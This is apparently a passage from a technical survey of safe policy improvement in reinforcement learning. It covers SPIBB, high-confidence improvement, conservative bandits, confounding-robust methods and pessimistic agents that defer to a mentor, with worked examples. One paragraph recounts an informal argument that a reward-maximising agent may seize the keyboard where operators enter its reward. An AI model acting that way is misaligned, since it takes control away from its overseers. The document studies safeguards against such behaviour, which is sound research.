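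In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, CQL scored 95.6 on a running-robot dataset that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour. Taking the minimum over many critics scored 99.0, and An and colleagues' version with diversified slopes scored 104.8. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported only 62.4 for CQL on a dataset of the same name, so differences in code, tuning or dataset version can matter more than differences between methods. Wang and colleagues didn't include plain cloning, but the nearest substitute, a sequence model that imitates recorded actions given a target return, scored 91.6, only 4 points behind CQL.

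*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested CQL with a far-from-expert demonstrator, a cautious driving controller with moderate speed and reward. CQL improved fastest at first because it made good use of the demonstrations, but it later fell behind. The paper attributes this to CQL strongly penalizing actions outside the data, which kept the learner from developing the behaviour needed to overtake a vehicle in its way. Overtaking takes many consecutive departures from the controller's actions, and CQL penalizes each one.

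## Guarantees of doing no worse than the demonstrator

Rules that evaluate one action at a time can block an improvement that takes many steps, such as overtaking a slow car. An operator can instead treat the demonstrator as a baseline policy and require a complete new policy to achieve at least as high a return. The improvement theorem of conservative Q-learning and TS2C's bound also compare whole policies, but the theorem requires enormous datasets and the bound assumes exact Q-values.

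### Testing a candidate policy on separate data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the operator choose a minimum return ρ₋ and an error rate δ, such as 5%. Their algorithm outputs a policy whose expected return is below ρ₋ with probability at most δ. It needs recorded runs of the old policy and the probability with which that policy chose each action.

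1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches the training set for one candidate policy with a high estimated return that also looks likely to pass the test.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in service.

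Because only one candidate is evaluated on the test set, the bound doesn't have to be wider to account for the many policies in the search.

The candidate has never run, so the algorithm estimates its return by importance sampling. It multiplies the return of each recorded run by

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

where π is the candidate and π_b the baseline. Suppose that the baseline takes action *a* with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps, and the candidate takes it with probability 0.9. A run with *a* at every step gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Such runs make up 35% of the candidate's behaviour but only one in 1,024 of the recorded runs, and a dataset of 900 runs contains none of them about 40% of the time. The estimate is therefore very noisy, and longer runs make it worse. If the baseline never takes an action that the candidate relies on, the estimate is too low on average, because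 Thomas and colleagues scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. The candidate then tends to fail the test, which can be a missed improvement but not a wrongful override.

They tried three lower bounds. A concentration inequality holds for any distribution of the weighted returns. Student's t-test assumes that their average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the average's distribution by resampling the data 2,000 times. On samples from a skewed distribution like that of weighted returns, the 95% bound from the concentration inequality never failed in 100,000 trials, so it was far too cautious. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

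The more cautious bound needs more data. On a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the version with the concentration inequality needed 900 runs to improve the policy. A variant that limits how far the candidate can move from the old policy needed 400. With the bootstrap, a version that repeats the procedure as new runs arrive needed as few as 50. Wrong approvals were rarer than the allowed 5% in every test. None occurred in a small gridworld or in a targeted advertising simulation built from a company's data, and the rate on the car task stayed below 0.6%.

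The guarantee covers each test separately, so after k tests with error rate δ, the chance that at least one bad policy has passed can be as high as kδ. With δ = 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 tests, which leaves no guarantee for the whole process. The test also treats ρ₋ as exact, although Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the old policy's return. If that estimate is 0.05 too low, a policy whose true return is 0.05 below the old policy's still satisfies the guarantee.

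### Copying the demonstrator where records are few

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out that the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the length of a run. They avoid the problem by considering only policies they can evaluate from the data.

1. The algorithm counts the records of each state-action pair and builds a model of the environment from the observed transitions and average rewards.
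2. It puts every pair with fewer than N∧ records in the "bootstrapped set". For these pairs, the new policy must take the action with the baseline's probability.
3. In each state, it gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest Q-value in the model.
4. It recomputes the Q-values for the new policy and repeats step 3 until the policy stops changing.

A second variant lets the new policy take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. The table shows an invented state with 100 records, a third action *c*, and a threshold of 10.

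| Action | Baseline probability | Records | Q-value in the model | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0.70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 0.25 | 25 | 11 | 0.95 | 1 |
| *c* | 0.05 | 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the model gave *c* a value of 14 instead of 4, both variants would take it 5% of the time, because neither can raise its probability. The second variant has no proof of safety, since the low value of *c* may come from five unlucky records. In most of the experiments, the second variant still did better than the first and was safer, probably because an action that a competent demonstrator rarely takes is usually a bad one. When the data came from a random policy, the first variant did slightly better.

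Once actions have passed the threshold, SPIBB compares them only by their estimated values and ignores uncertainty. In the example, *a* would get the same probability even if its estimated value were only 0.01 higher than *d*'s, or if its rewards were extremely noisy. SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities, which a set of human demonstrations doesn't include. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies what happens when the algorithm estimates them from the same data.

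### The count that the theorem requires

For the first variant, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's return is at least the baseline's minus ζ, where

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) · √((2 / N∧) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b))

V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| is the number of states. As in the improvement theorem of conservative Q-learning, ζ is an estimation error minus the improvement the model predicts.

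Their first experiment is a grid of 25 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so V_max = 1. With δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 25.6, of which 17.3 comes from the factor 2^|S|. The first term is then 80 · √(51.2/N∧):

| Records required per pair, N∧ | First term of ζ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 2 million | 0.4 |
| 8.2 million | 0.2 |
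| 33 million | 0.1 |

The baseline's return in this grid is 0.4 and the best possible return is 0.6. Until N∧ reaches about 2 million, the bound is uninformative because it can't rule out the new policy losing the whole 0.4. It can guarantee an improvement only when N∧ exceeds 8.2 million, even if the model predicts the largest possible improvement. The largest datasets in the experiment held 10,000 runs of very roughly 20 steps each, or about 200,000 records across all 100 state-action pairs.

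Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 20 in most of their benchmarks, values for which the theorem gives no guarantee. They generated 100,000 datasets per setting and measured the average return over the worst 1% of runs. This average still stayed above the baseline, except for the first variant with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs. Learning from the model without a threshold beat the baseline on average but quite often produced a disastrous policy, even from large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear once or twice among thousands of runs, and a lucky outcome there misleads the learner. A threshold of 5 is enough to exclude these actions.

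They also compared SPIBB with a method that subtracts κ/√N from the estimated reward of a state-action pair with N records, much like a lower confidence bound. With κ = 0.003, this method matched the average return of SPIBB's better variant, but its worst runs on small datasets fell below the baseline. At 0.002 or less it behaved as if it had no penalty, and at 0.004 or more the agent tended to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of going to the goal. An agent that avoids uncertainty altogether can therefore end up somewhere the demonstrator would never stay. SPIBB avoids this problem because it falls back on the demonstrator's behaviour.

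The value of that default depends on how good the demonstrator is. Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline's quality on random problems with 50 states. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal behaviour, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small datasets. When it was nine tenths of the way, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

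For a simulated helicopter, they replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain and trained a neural network. Without a threshold, the learned policy was worse than the baseline on average. A threshold of 1 was enough to improve the average, and a threshold of 8 also improved the worst 10% of runs.

### A budget for uncertain changes

In SPIBB, one extra record can change an action from untouchable to fully available. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Soft-SPIBB), replace the threshold with a budget ε in each state:

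Σₐ e(s, *a*) · |π(*a*|s) − π_b(*a*|s)| ≤ ε

Here e is an error bound that shrinks as the number of records grows. One version is e = √((2/N) · log(2|S||A|/δ)). With the grid's 25 states and four actions in the logarithm, e in the three-action state is 0.49 for *d*, 0.81 for *a* and 1.82 for *c*. With a budget of 0.1, the learner can move 7.7 percentage points of probability from *d* to *a*, or 4.3 points from *d* to *c*. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would allow a complete switch to *a* and no increase for *c*.

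Nadjahi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers policies whose actions in every state are, on average, at least as good as the baseline's according to the model's values for the baseline. Such a policy loses at most ε · V_max / (1 − γ). In the grid problem with ε = 0.1, this bound is 2, which is more than the largest possible return. Limiting the loss to 0.1 would require ε = 0.005. Switching completely from one action to another recorded equally often would then take about 2.7 million records of each. This is a twelfth of what SPIBB requires for the same loss, but still impractical.

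The second guarantee covers the full algorithm, which improves the policy repeatedly. It depends on the assumption that the uncertainty about the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this assumption fails in very simple cases. If an action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, 100 records of the action give about 50 records of each final state. The uncertainty at each final state is then √2 times as large, which breaks the assumption for any discount factor γ above 0.71. On the random 50-state problems, they found no discount factor above 0.6 at which the assumption held for all pairs.

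Scholl and colleagues repaired the first guarantee by estimating the baseline's Q-values from recorded returns instead of from the model, and built an algorithm that satisfies its conditions. But the best performer in the SPIBB family was an unproven variant that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. When they tuned every method for performance, the best settings for all the Soft-SPIBB versions had δ = 1, so the guarantee holds with probability at least zero. Similarly, when Laroche and colleagues tuned high-confidence policy improvement for their grid problem, the best setting for the allowed error rate was 0.9. In practice, then, the thresholds in these rules are chosen by simulation, although the form of the rules comes from the theorems.

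Recent work mostly tries to reduce the data needed or extend the setting. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) keeps SPIBB's rule but uses known structure in the environment to learn more from each record. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe improvement with a shield, a component that rules out actions likely to violate a safety requirement. The shield is useful because a new policy can match the demonstrator's return and still cause accidents that the reward barely penalises.

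Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, apply the idea to an agent that learns while acting. They prove that its return never falls between updates if each new policy stays close enough to the current one, and they link the errors of a learned environment model to the quality of the agent's internal representation. Their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods on 57 Atari games. The baseline is the agent's own previous policy, so the agent is guaranteed to do no worse than a demonstrator only if training starts from a policy that already matches the demonstrator's performance.

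### Paying for trials with the demonstrator's reward

An agent restricted to a fixed dataset can't test an action that the demonstrator avoids. Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, allow such tests but limit their total cost. The agent faces a one-step choice in each round, and after every round it must satisfy a constraint, with high probability:

agent's total expected reward ≥ (1 − α) · baseline's total expected reward

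Suppose the baseline action is known to earn 0.5 on average and the permitted loss α is 10%. The required total then rises by 0.45 each round, so each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action may earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so nine baseline plays build up enough budget for one trial. After these ten rounds the agent has earned at least 4.5, exactly 90% of the baseline's 5.

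A typical algorithm takes three steps in each round:

1. It picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, meaning the one that could plausibly be best.
2. It adds up the reward it can count on, using the known average for baseline plays and lower confidence bounds for its own past trials and the proposed one.
3. If the total meets the constraint, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which builds up what *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls a "conservative budget".

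A conservative bandit avoids starvation because trials use less of its budget as evidence accumulates. When the lower bound on the new action reaches 0.3, a trial draws 0.15 from the budget, the amount that three baseline plays add, and from 0.45 upwards it draws nothing. If the action's true value is 0.7, its lower bound is about 0.56 after 100 trials, and those trials take at most 1,000 rounds. The agent also revalues its earlier trials at the higher bound, which refills the budget.

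The number of baseline plays needed for a trial depends on the untried action's worst possible reward. If that reward were −100 instead of 0, one trial would need 2,009 baseline plays. If the possible loss has no limit, no number of plays is enough. The method also assumes that a bad trial affects only its own round, but a robot that drops a tool may be unable to continue the task.

Kazerouni and colleagues extended the approach in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) to problems in which the reward is a linear function of an action's features, so trying one action also gives information about similar ones. They first assume that the baseline's reward is known and then drop this assumption. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) keeps the assumption on the grounds that a strategy in long use, such as a farmer's usual one, will have produced plenty of data.

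*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, under which every round must earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward. The agent can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a risky trial, so it can never try an action that might earn nothing unless related actions provide evidence about it. If the agent can blend actions and the reward is linear, however, a blend of 90% baseline and 10% new action earns at least 0.45 in the example, which just meets the constraint.

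### A demonstrator who sees more than the learner

The bounds on estimation error all assume that records of an action show what would happen if the learner took it. This assumption fails when the demonstrator acts on information that the data don't contain.

Suppose a doctor chooses between treatments *a* and *d*. Treatment *a* has a value of 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the other half, while *d* has a value of 0.6 for everyone. The doctor can tell the two groups apart from unrecorded conversations and gives *a* only to those it helps, so her patients average 0.8. In the records, *a* always earned 1 and *d* always earned 0.6. With 10,000 records of each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound above 0.98 on the value of *a*, but a learner that overrides the doctor and gives everyone *a* averages only 0.5.

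None of the tests for a fixed dataset detects this. Both treatments pass any reasonable count threshold, so SPIBB switches entirely to *a*. Importance sampling doubles the weight of the patients who received *a*, ignores the others and estimates a value of 1, so high-confidence policy improvement approves the switch. Even copying the doctor doesn't match her results, because a learner that reproduces her frequencies by giving each treatment to a random half of the patients averages only 0.55. A conservative bandit's own trials would reveal the problem, because they don't depend on the hidden information and would show that *a* averages 0.5.

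*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) motivates its method with the case of hormone replacement therapy. Observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. In a parallel randomised trial, the rate of heart disease among women on the therapy was so high that the researchers stopped that arm early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

### Limiting the effect of hidden information

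Kallus and Zhou assume that hidden information influenced the recorded choices only up to a stated limit. Let ẽ be the share of patients with the same recorded features who received treatment *a*, and let e be a particular patient's true probability of receiving it, which may also depend on how that patient would respond. The odds e/(1 − e) and ẽ/(1 − ẽ) may differ by at most a factor of Γ. With Γ = 1, the records contain everything relevant. If half of the patients received *a*, then Γ = 2 means that each patient's true probability was between one third and two thirds.

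Importance sampling weights each recorded outcome by 1/ẽ. Under the limit, the correct weight can lie anywhere between

1 + (1 − ẽ) / (Γẽ) and 1 + Γ(1 − ẽ) / ẽ

which is 1.5 to 3 for ẽ = 0.5 and Γ = 2. Kallus and Zhou consider all the weights in this range and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a baseline, such as treating everyone or no one.

In another invented example, half of the patients received *a* and 70% of them recovered, while 50% recovered under *d*. The baseline gives everyone *d*. In the worst case for *a*, its recoveries get the lowest weight and its failures the highest, and the reverse holds for *d*. The weighted recovery rates are then:

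| Γ | Lowest rate for *a* | Highest rate for *d* | Worst-case gain from *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | +0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.13 |

The gain disappears at Γ of about 1.53, and above that the method keeps the baseline. More records of the same kind wouldn't change the table, because the range of weights depends on ẽ and Γ, not on the number of patients. Γ can't be estimated from the data, so someone who knows how the doctors made their decisions has to judge it. For the doctor in the first example, no finite Γ is large enough, because she always gave *a* to one group and never to the other.

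As with ATAC's relative pessimism, the criterion must be the worst-case gain over the baseline. At Γ = 2 the lowest rate is 0.54 for *a* and 0.33 for *d*, so a rule that compares the two worst cases picks *a*, although *a* could be worse than *d* by 0.13. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes these two criteria, notes that they agree when there is no hidden information, and derives a sharp version of the worst-case gain over any given baseline. The ranges in the table are slightly too wide, because the true weights for each action must also average 1/ẽ, which is 2 here. Requiring that changes the last entry from −0.13 to about −0.08, which is still negative, so the criterion still favors the baseline.

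Kallus and Zhou prove that their policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that vanishes as the data grow, provided that the true influence of hidden information is within the limit. Their baseline is a policy that the learner could carry out, such as "treat everyone with *d*", and beating it doesn't mean beating a doctor who sees more than the records show. But the doctor's average result is in the data, so an operator can compare it with the learner's worst case. In the first example, a learner without her information can reach at most 0.6 against her 0.8, so the operator should leave the decision to her.

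They tested the method on partly synthetic data from the hormone therapy studies, learning policies from the observational records and evaluating them on the randomised trial. Methods that ignored hidden information caused harm, while theirs could improve on the baseline across a range of assumed treatment effects. The analysis covers a single decision per patient. If hidden information influences each of ten successive decisions with Γ = 2 and ẽ = 0.5, the largest possible weight on a run is 1,024 times the smallest, and departing from the baseline will rarely look better in the worst case.

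## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

Conservative bandits can make up for a bad trial by playing the baseline for a while, but some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one environment, action *a* always gives a reward of 1, while taking action *b* once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so every learning rule does badly in at least one of the two.

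A mentor removes this problem because the agent can ask the mentor to act and see which action the mentor picks, without having to try the other one. The agent then needs a rule for when to ask.

### The worst case over whole worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that uses complete world-models instead of Q-values. A world-model gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward after any history of interaction, so it can describe an environment that never returns to the same state. The agent starts with a prior weight on each model in a possibly infinite list. After every step, it computes the posterior by multiplying each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

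The agent then chooses a policy in four steps:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a constant β.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models gives.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Call this value Y, the pessimistic value.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, so values also lie between 0 and 1. In an invented example, four models remain and the agent chooses between two plans.

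| World-model | Posterior | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | any | any |

With β = 0.95, the first two models cover only 0.90 of the posterior, so the agent adds the third and reaches 0.98. The bold plan's lowest value is then 0.1 and the cautious plan's is 0.5, so the agent chooses the cautious plan. With β = 0.85, the first two models are enough. The bold plan's lowest value is then 0.8 and the cautious plan's is 0.6, so the agent chooses the bold plan. An agent that maximised the average over all four models would also choose the bold plan, which averages at least 0.79, while the cautious plan averages at most 0.60.

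### When the agent asks

The agent also keeps a posterior over mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It updates this posterior only on steps when the mentor acted. At every step it samples one world-model and one mentor-model from the two posteriors and calculates X, the value of that mentor's policy in that world. It then draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2, and hands the step to the mentor if

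X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

Suppose the sampled mentor value is 0.7. At β = 0.95, Y is 0.5, so the agent defers if Z is below 0.2, which happens 10% of the time. At β = 0.85, Y is 0.8 and the agent never defers on this sample.

Comparing X and Y leads the agent to defer where the mentor might do much better, but with this noise the comparison triggers deferral at most half the time, because X can't exceed 1. An agent whose pessimistic value is 0.01 will still act alone on most steps. The safety result therefore depends on the second condition, Y = 0, which is the only case where the agent always hands over control. It holds when every policy earns nothing in some plausible world.

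### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any fixed margin, however small, the value of the agent's policy eventually stays within that margin of the mentor's value or exceeds it, with probability 1. They argue by contradiction, first assuming that the mentor's policy is better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps.

- The posterior weights of the true world-model and the true mentor-model never sink to zero. The agent therefore keeps sampling that pair, and the noise is sometimes smaller than the margin, so the agent keeps asking.
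- These queries show the agent what the mentor's behaviour leads to. Models that predict it wrongly lose their weight, until all the models in the top set agree with the truth about the next k steps under the mentor's policy.
- The worst-case value of copying the mentor for k steps is then close to its true value. Since the agent's own policy has the highest worst-case value available, the mentor's advantage must come from more than k steps ahead.
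- The same argument works for every k, and discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible. The margin therefore can't exist.

Their second result, that the probability of asking goes to zero, follows from a slightly more general version of the first. For any pair of models that keeps a positive weight, the sampled mentor's advantage over the pessimistic value shrinks to zero or below. The noise is always positive, so the comparison triggers a request less and less often. The zero condition triggers one only finitely often, because Cohen and Hutter assume that every reward the agent observes is at least a fixed positive amount.

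Neither result includes a rate. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/t, the mentor would act about 14 times in a million steps. If it were 1/√t, the mentor would act about 2,000 times. Both rates are consistent with the theorem.

The first result also compares the agent's policy with the mentor's, starting from the history the agent has already reached. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies this result easily, because the mentor would do equally badly from there. The third result addresses avoiding traps.

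### Never being the first to cause an event

An event E is any set of histories, each ending in an action, such as "the agent has just disabled its own brakes". Cohen and Hutter's third result covers events that haven't happened yet:

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E while acting on the agent's behalf. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

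The proof uses an imaginary world, the twin, that matches the real one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, the twin and the true model make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a fraction x of its prior is at most x. So if β is close enough to 1, the twin very probably stays in the top set. While it does, any plan that would trigger E now has a worst-case value of zero, because it is worth zero in the twin. The agent either has a plan with a higher worst-case value or, if every plan's worst-case value is zero, asks the mentor.

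The model class must contain the twin as well as the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within given limits on time and memory. The guarantee then covers the events that a program can detect within similar limits.

The proof, unlike the theorem statement, also shows that one value of β protects simultaneously against every event whose constant is at least c, with the same failure probability. This is because the proof's only probabilistic condition is that the true model's weight stays high, and that condition is the same for all events. Lower confidence bounds needed a wider margin for each additional action and state, but no such correction is necessary here.

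### How much pessimism the guarantee needs

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and the twin for some event has a thousandth of that, 0.00001. At β = 0.95 the subtracted term is 0.05 / 0.00001 = 5,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For the theorem to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the weight on the true model. This helps only partly, because the experience can't change the ratio c. Even if the true model's weight rises to 0.5, β must still be 0.999995.

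The ratio shrinks as the event gets more complicated. If the prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, the ratio is about 0.001 for an event that takes 10 bits to describe and about 10⁻³⁰ for one that takes 100 bits. The agent is therefore well protected against simple events but hardly protected against complicated ones, unless β is extremely close to 1.

This weakens the argument that the agent will outperform people. Cohen and Hutter can't prove that it will in complex environments, so they suggest informally that people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that an agent with β = 0.99 would exploit them. This seems plausible, but in the example above, β = 0.99 gives no safety guarantee. With a β high enough to give one, the agent could exploit only patterns it was almost perfectly sure of.

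The published algorithm is also infeasible to run, because it chooses each action by going through every possible future up to a planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, this horizon is 459 steps, which gives about 10⁴¹⁴ futures even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards per step. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation that may inspire practical approximations, and say that it is tractable only with very simple models.

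### Doing better than the mentor, and where that leads

A very pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The mentor's average reward is 0.75 per step. They prove that the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would have only a small chance of ever happening. With the pessimistic agent, E happens with probability 1. But the precedent theorem implies that, for β near 1, the agent very probably doesn't cause E itself, so the heads that triggers E very probably comes from an honest toss by the mentor.

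The theorem therefore limits who takes the last step towards an event, but it doesn't stop the agent from bringing the world close to it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a catastrophe probably won't happen if the mentor wouldn't cause it. This holds only if the mentor would avoid the catastrophe from every situation in which the agent may hand over control, including situations the mentor would never have got into. For example, a driver who never crashes on their own trips may still crash if a car gives them the wheel at high speed on an icy bend.

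Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about rewards that people assign by hand. The agent may find it plausible that its reward is either the operators' satisfaction or whatever number someone enters at a keyboard. An agent that maximises expected reward has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which. The pessimistic agent gives this plan the lower of its values under the two explanations, which is presumably small if the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. They present this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

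### Whole worlds instead of critics' scores

Unlike the critic-based gates, Cohen and Hutter's agent is uncertain about which complete model of the world is true. The prior and the evidence fully determine the posterior weight of each model, so random initialization has no effect. Calibration is still a problem, because a prior that gives the true model a tiny weight leads to poor decisions for a long time.

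Taking the worst case over whole worlds can also be less pessimistic about a long plan than taking it separately at each step. For example, if a two-step plan earns 1 and then 0 in one world, and 0 and then 1 in another, its total is 1 in both. Its worst case is therefore 1, but taking the worst case at each step gives 0. Cohen and Hutter define their agent using the worst case of the whole plan, but the algorithm in their appendix takes a new minimum at every step, so it is more pessimistic than the agent in their theorems.

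The other difference is that EDGE and IBRL see the expert's action before they choose, so they can reject a poor suggestion. The pessimistic agent decides whether to defer from its model of the mentor, and then has to accept whatever the mentor does. This suits a human mentor, who acts only when the agent asks, whereas a gate needs a proposal at every step. But the agent can't catch an obvious mistake before the mentor makes it, or treat a surprising proposal as a sign that the mentor knows something it doesn't.

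The mentor also solves only part of the starvation problem. The agent keeps asking while the mentor might be better, so it learns what the mentor's actions are worth, but it may never learn about a better action that the mentor doesn't take.

### Imitation that asks when its models disagree

An agent can apply the same caution without any reward. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to act at any step. It considers a model only if the model's posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives. It acts with those probabilities and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator to act.

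Suppose two models remain. One gives *d* a probability of 0.9 and *a* a probability of 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes *d* with probability 0.6 and *a* with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agree completely, the imitator always acts alone. If no action has positive probability under both models, it always asks.

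The guarantees require that the demonstrator's true policy is in the model class, with prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues prove that:

- The true policy stays among the models that the imitator considers with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, over all time, is at most |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³, where |A| is the number of actions. The query probability therefore goes to zero, although the total number of queries may be infinite.
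- As long as the true policy stays among the considered models, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.
- An event that is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout is also unlikely when the imitator runs, if the environment responds identically to both and the true policy stays among the considered models.

The last guarantee is the most similar to the precedent theorem. Unlike that theorem, it applies to the whole course of events, so it also limits how close the imitator can bring the world to an accident.

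In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked far less often than the bounds suggest. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the travel agent chooses each feature at random, with a probability that depends on the client. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their preferences. The imitator considered about half a million possible travel agents, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

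With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for those 32,768 steps. The bound on unlikely events is equally loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it becomes informative over 1,000 steps only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has millions of zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

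### Delegation with a finite list of hypotheses

Kosoy had earlier obtained explicit rates under much stronger assumptions. The agent is assumed to have N hypotheses, each describing the mentor's policy and an environment with finitely many states and actions. The mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") is assumed never to take an action that enters a trap, and to take the best long-term action in every state with probability above some ε.

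The agent proceeds in intervals. At the start of each, it samples a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has a positive probability of taking that action in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor.

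The agent is compared with the best possible policy rather than the mentor's. A mentor who acts at random in a world without traps satisfies the assumptions, and the agent still approaches the optimum. The bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as γ approaches 1, and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold.

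The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and small losses from recoverable errors, the bound on the loss drops below its trivial value only when the horizon exceeds about 70 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The designer must also fix γ in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

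Posteriors over worlds are usually impossible to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces them with a measure of distance. It assumes "local generalization", which means that in situation x, the action the mentor would take in a similar situation x′ is at most L · ‖x − x′‖ worse than the mentor's action for x itself. The agent doesn't need to know L.

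The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand per step, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Learning theory usually aims for an average loss that shrinks to zero, but here the total loss has to shrink to zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, only the mentor's answers.

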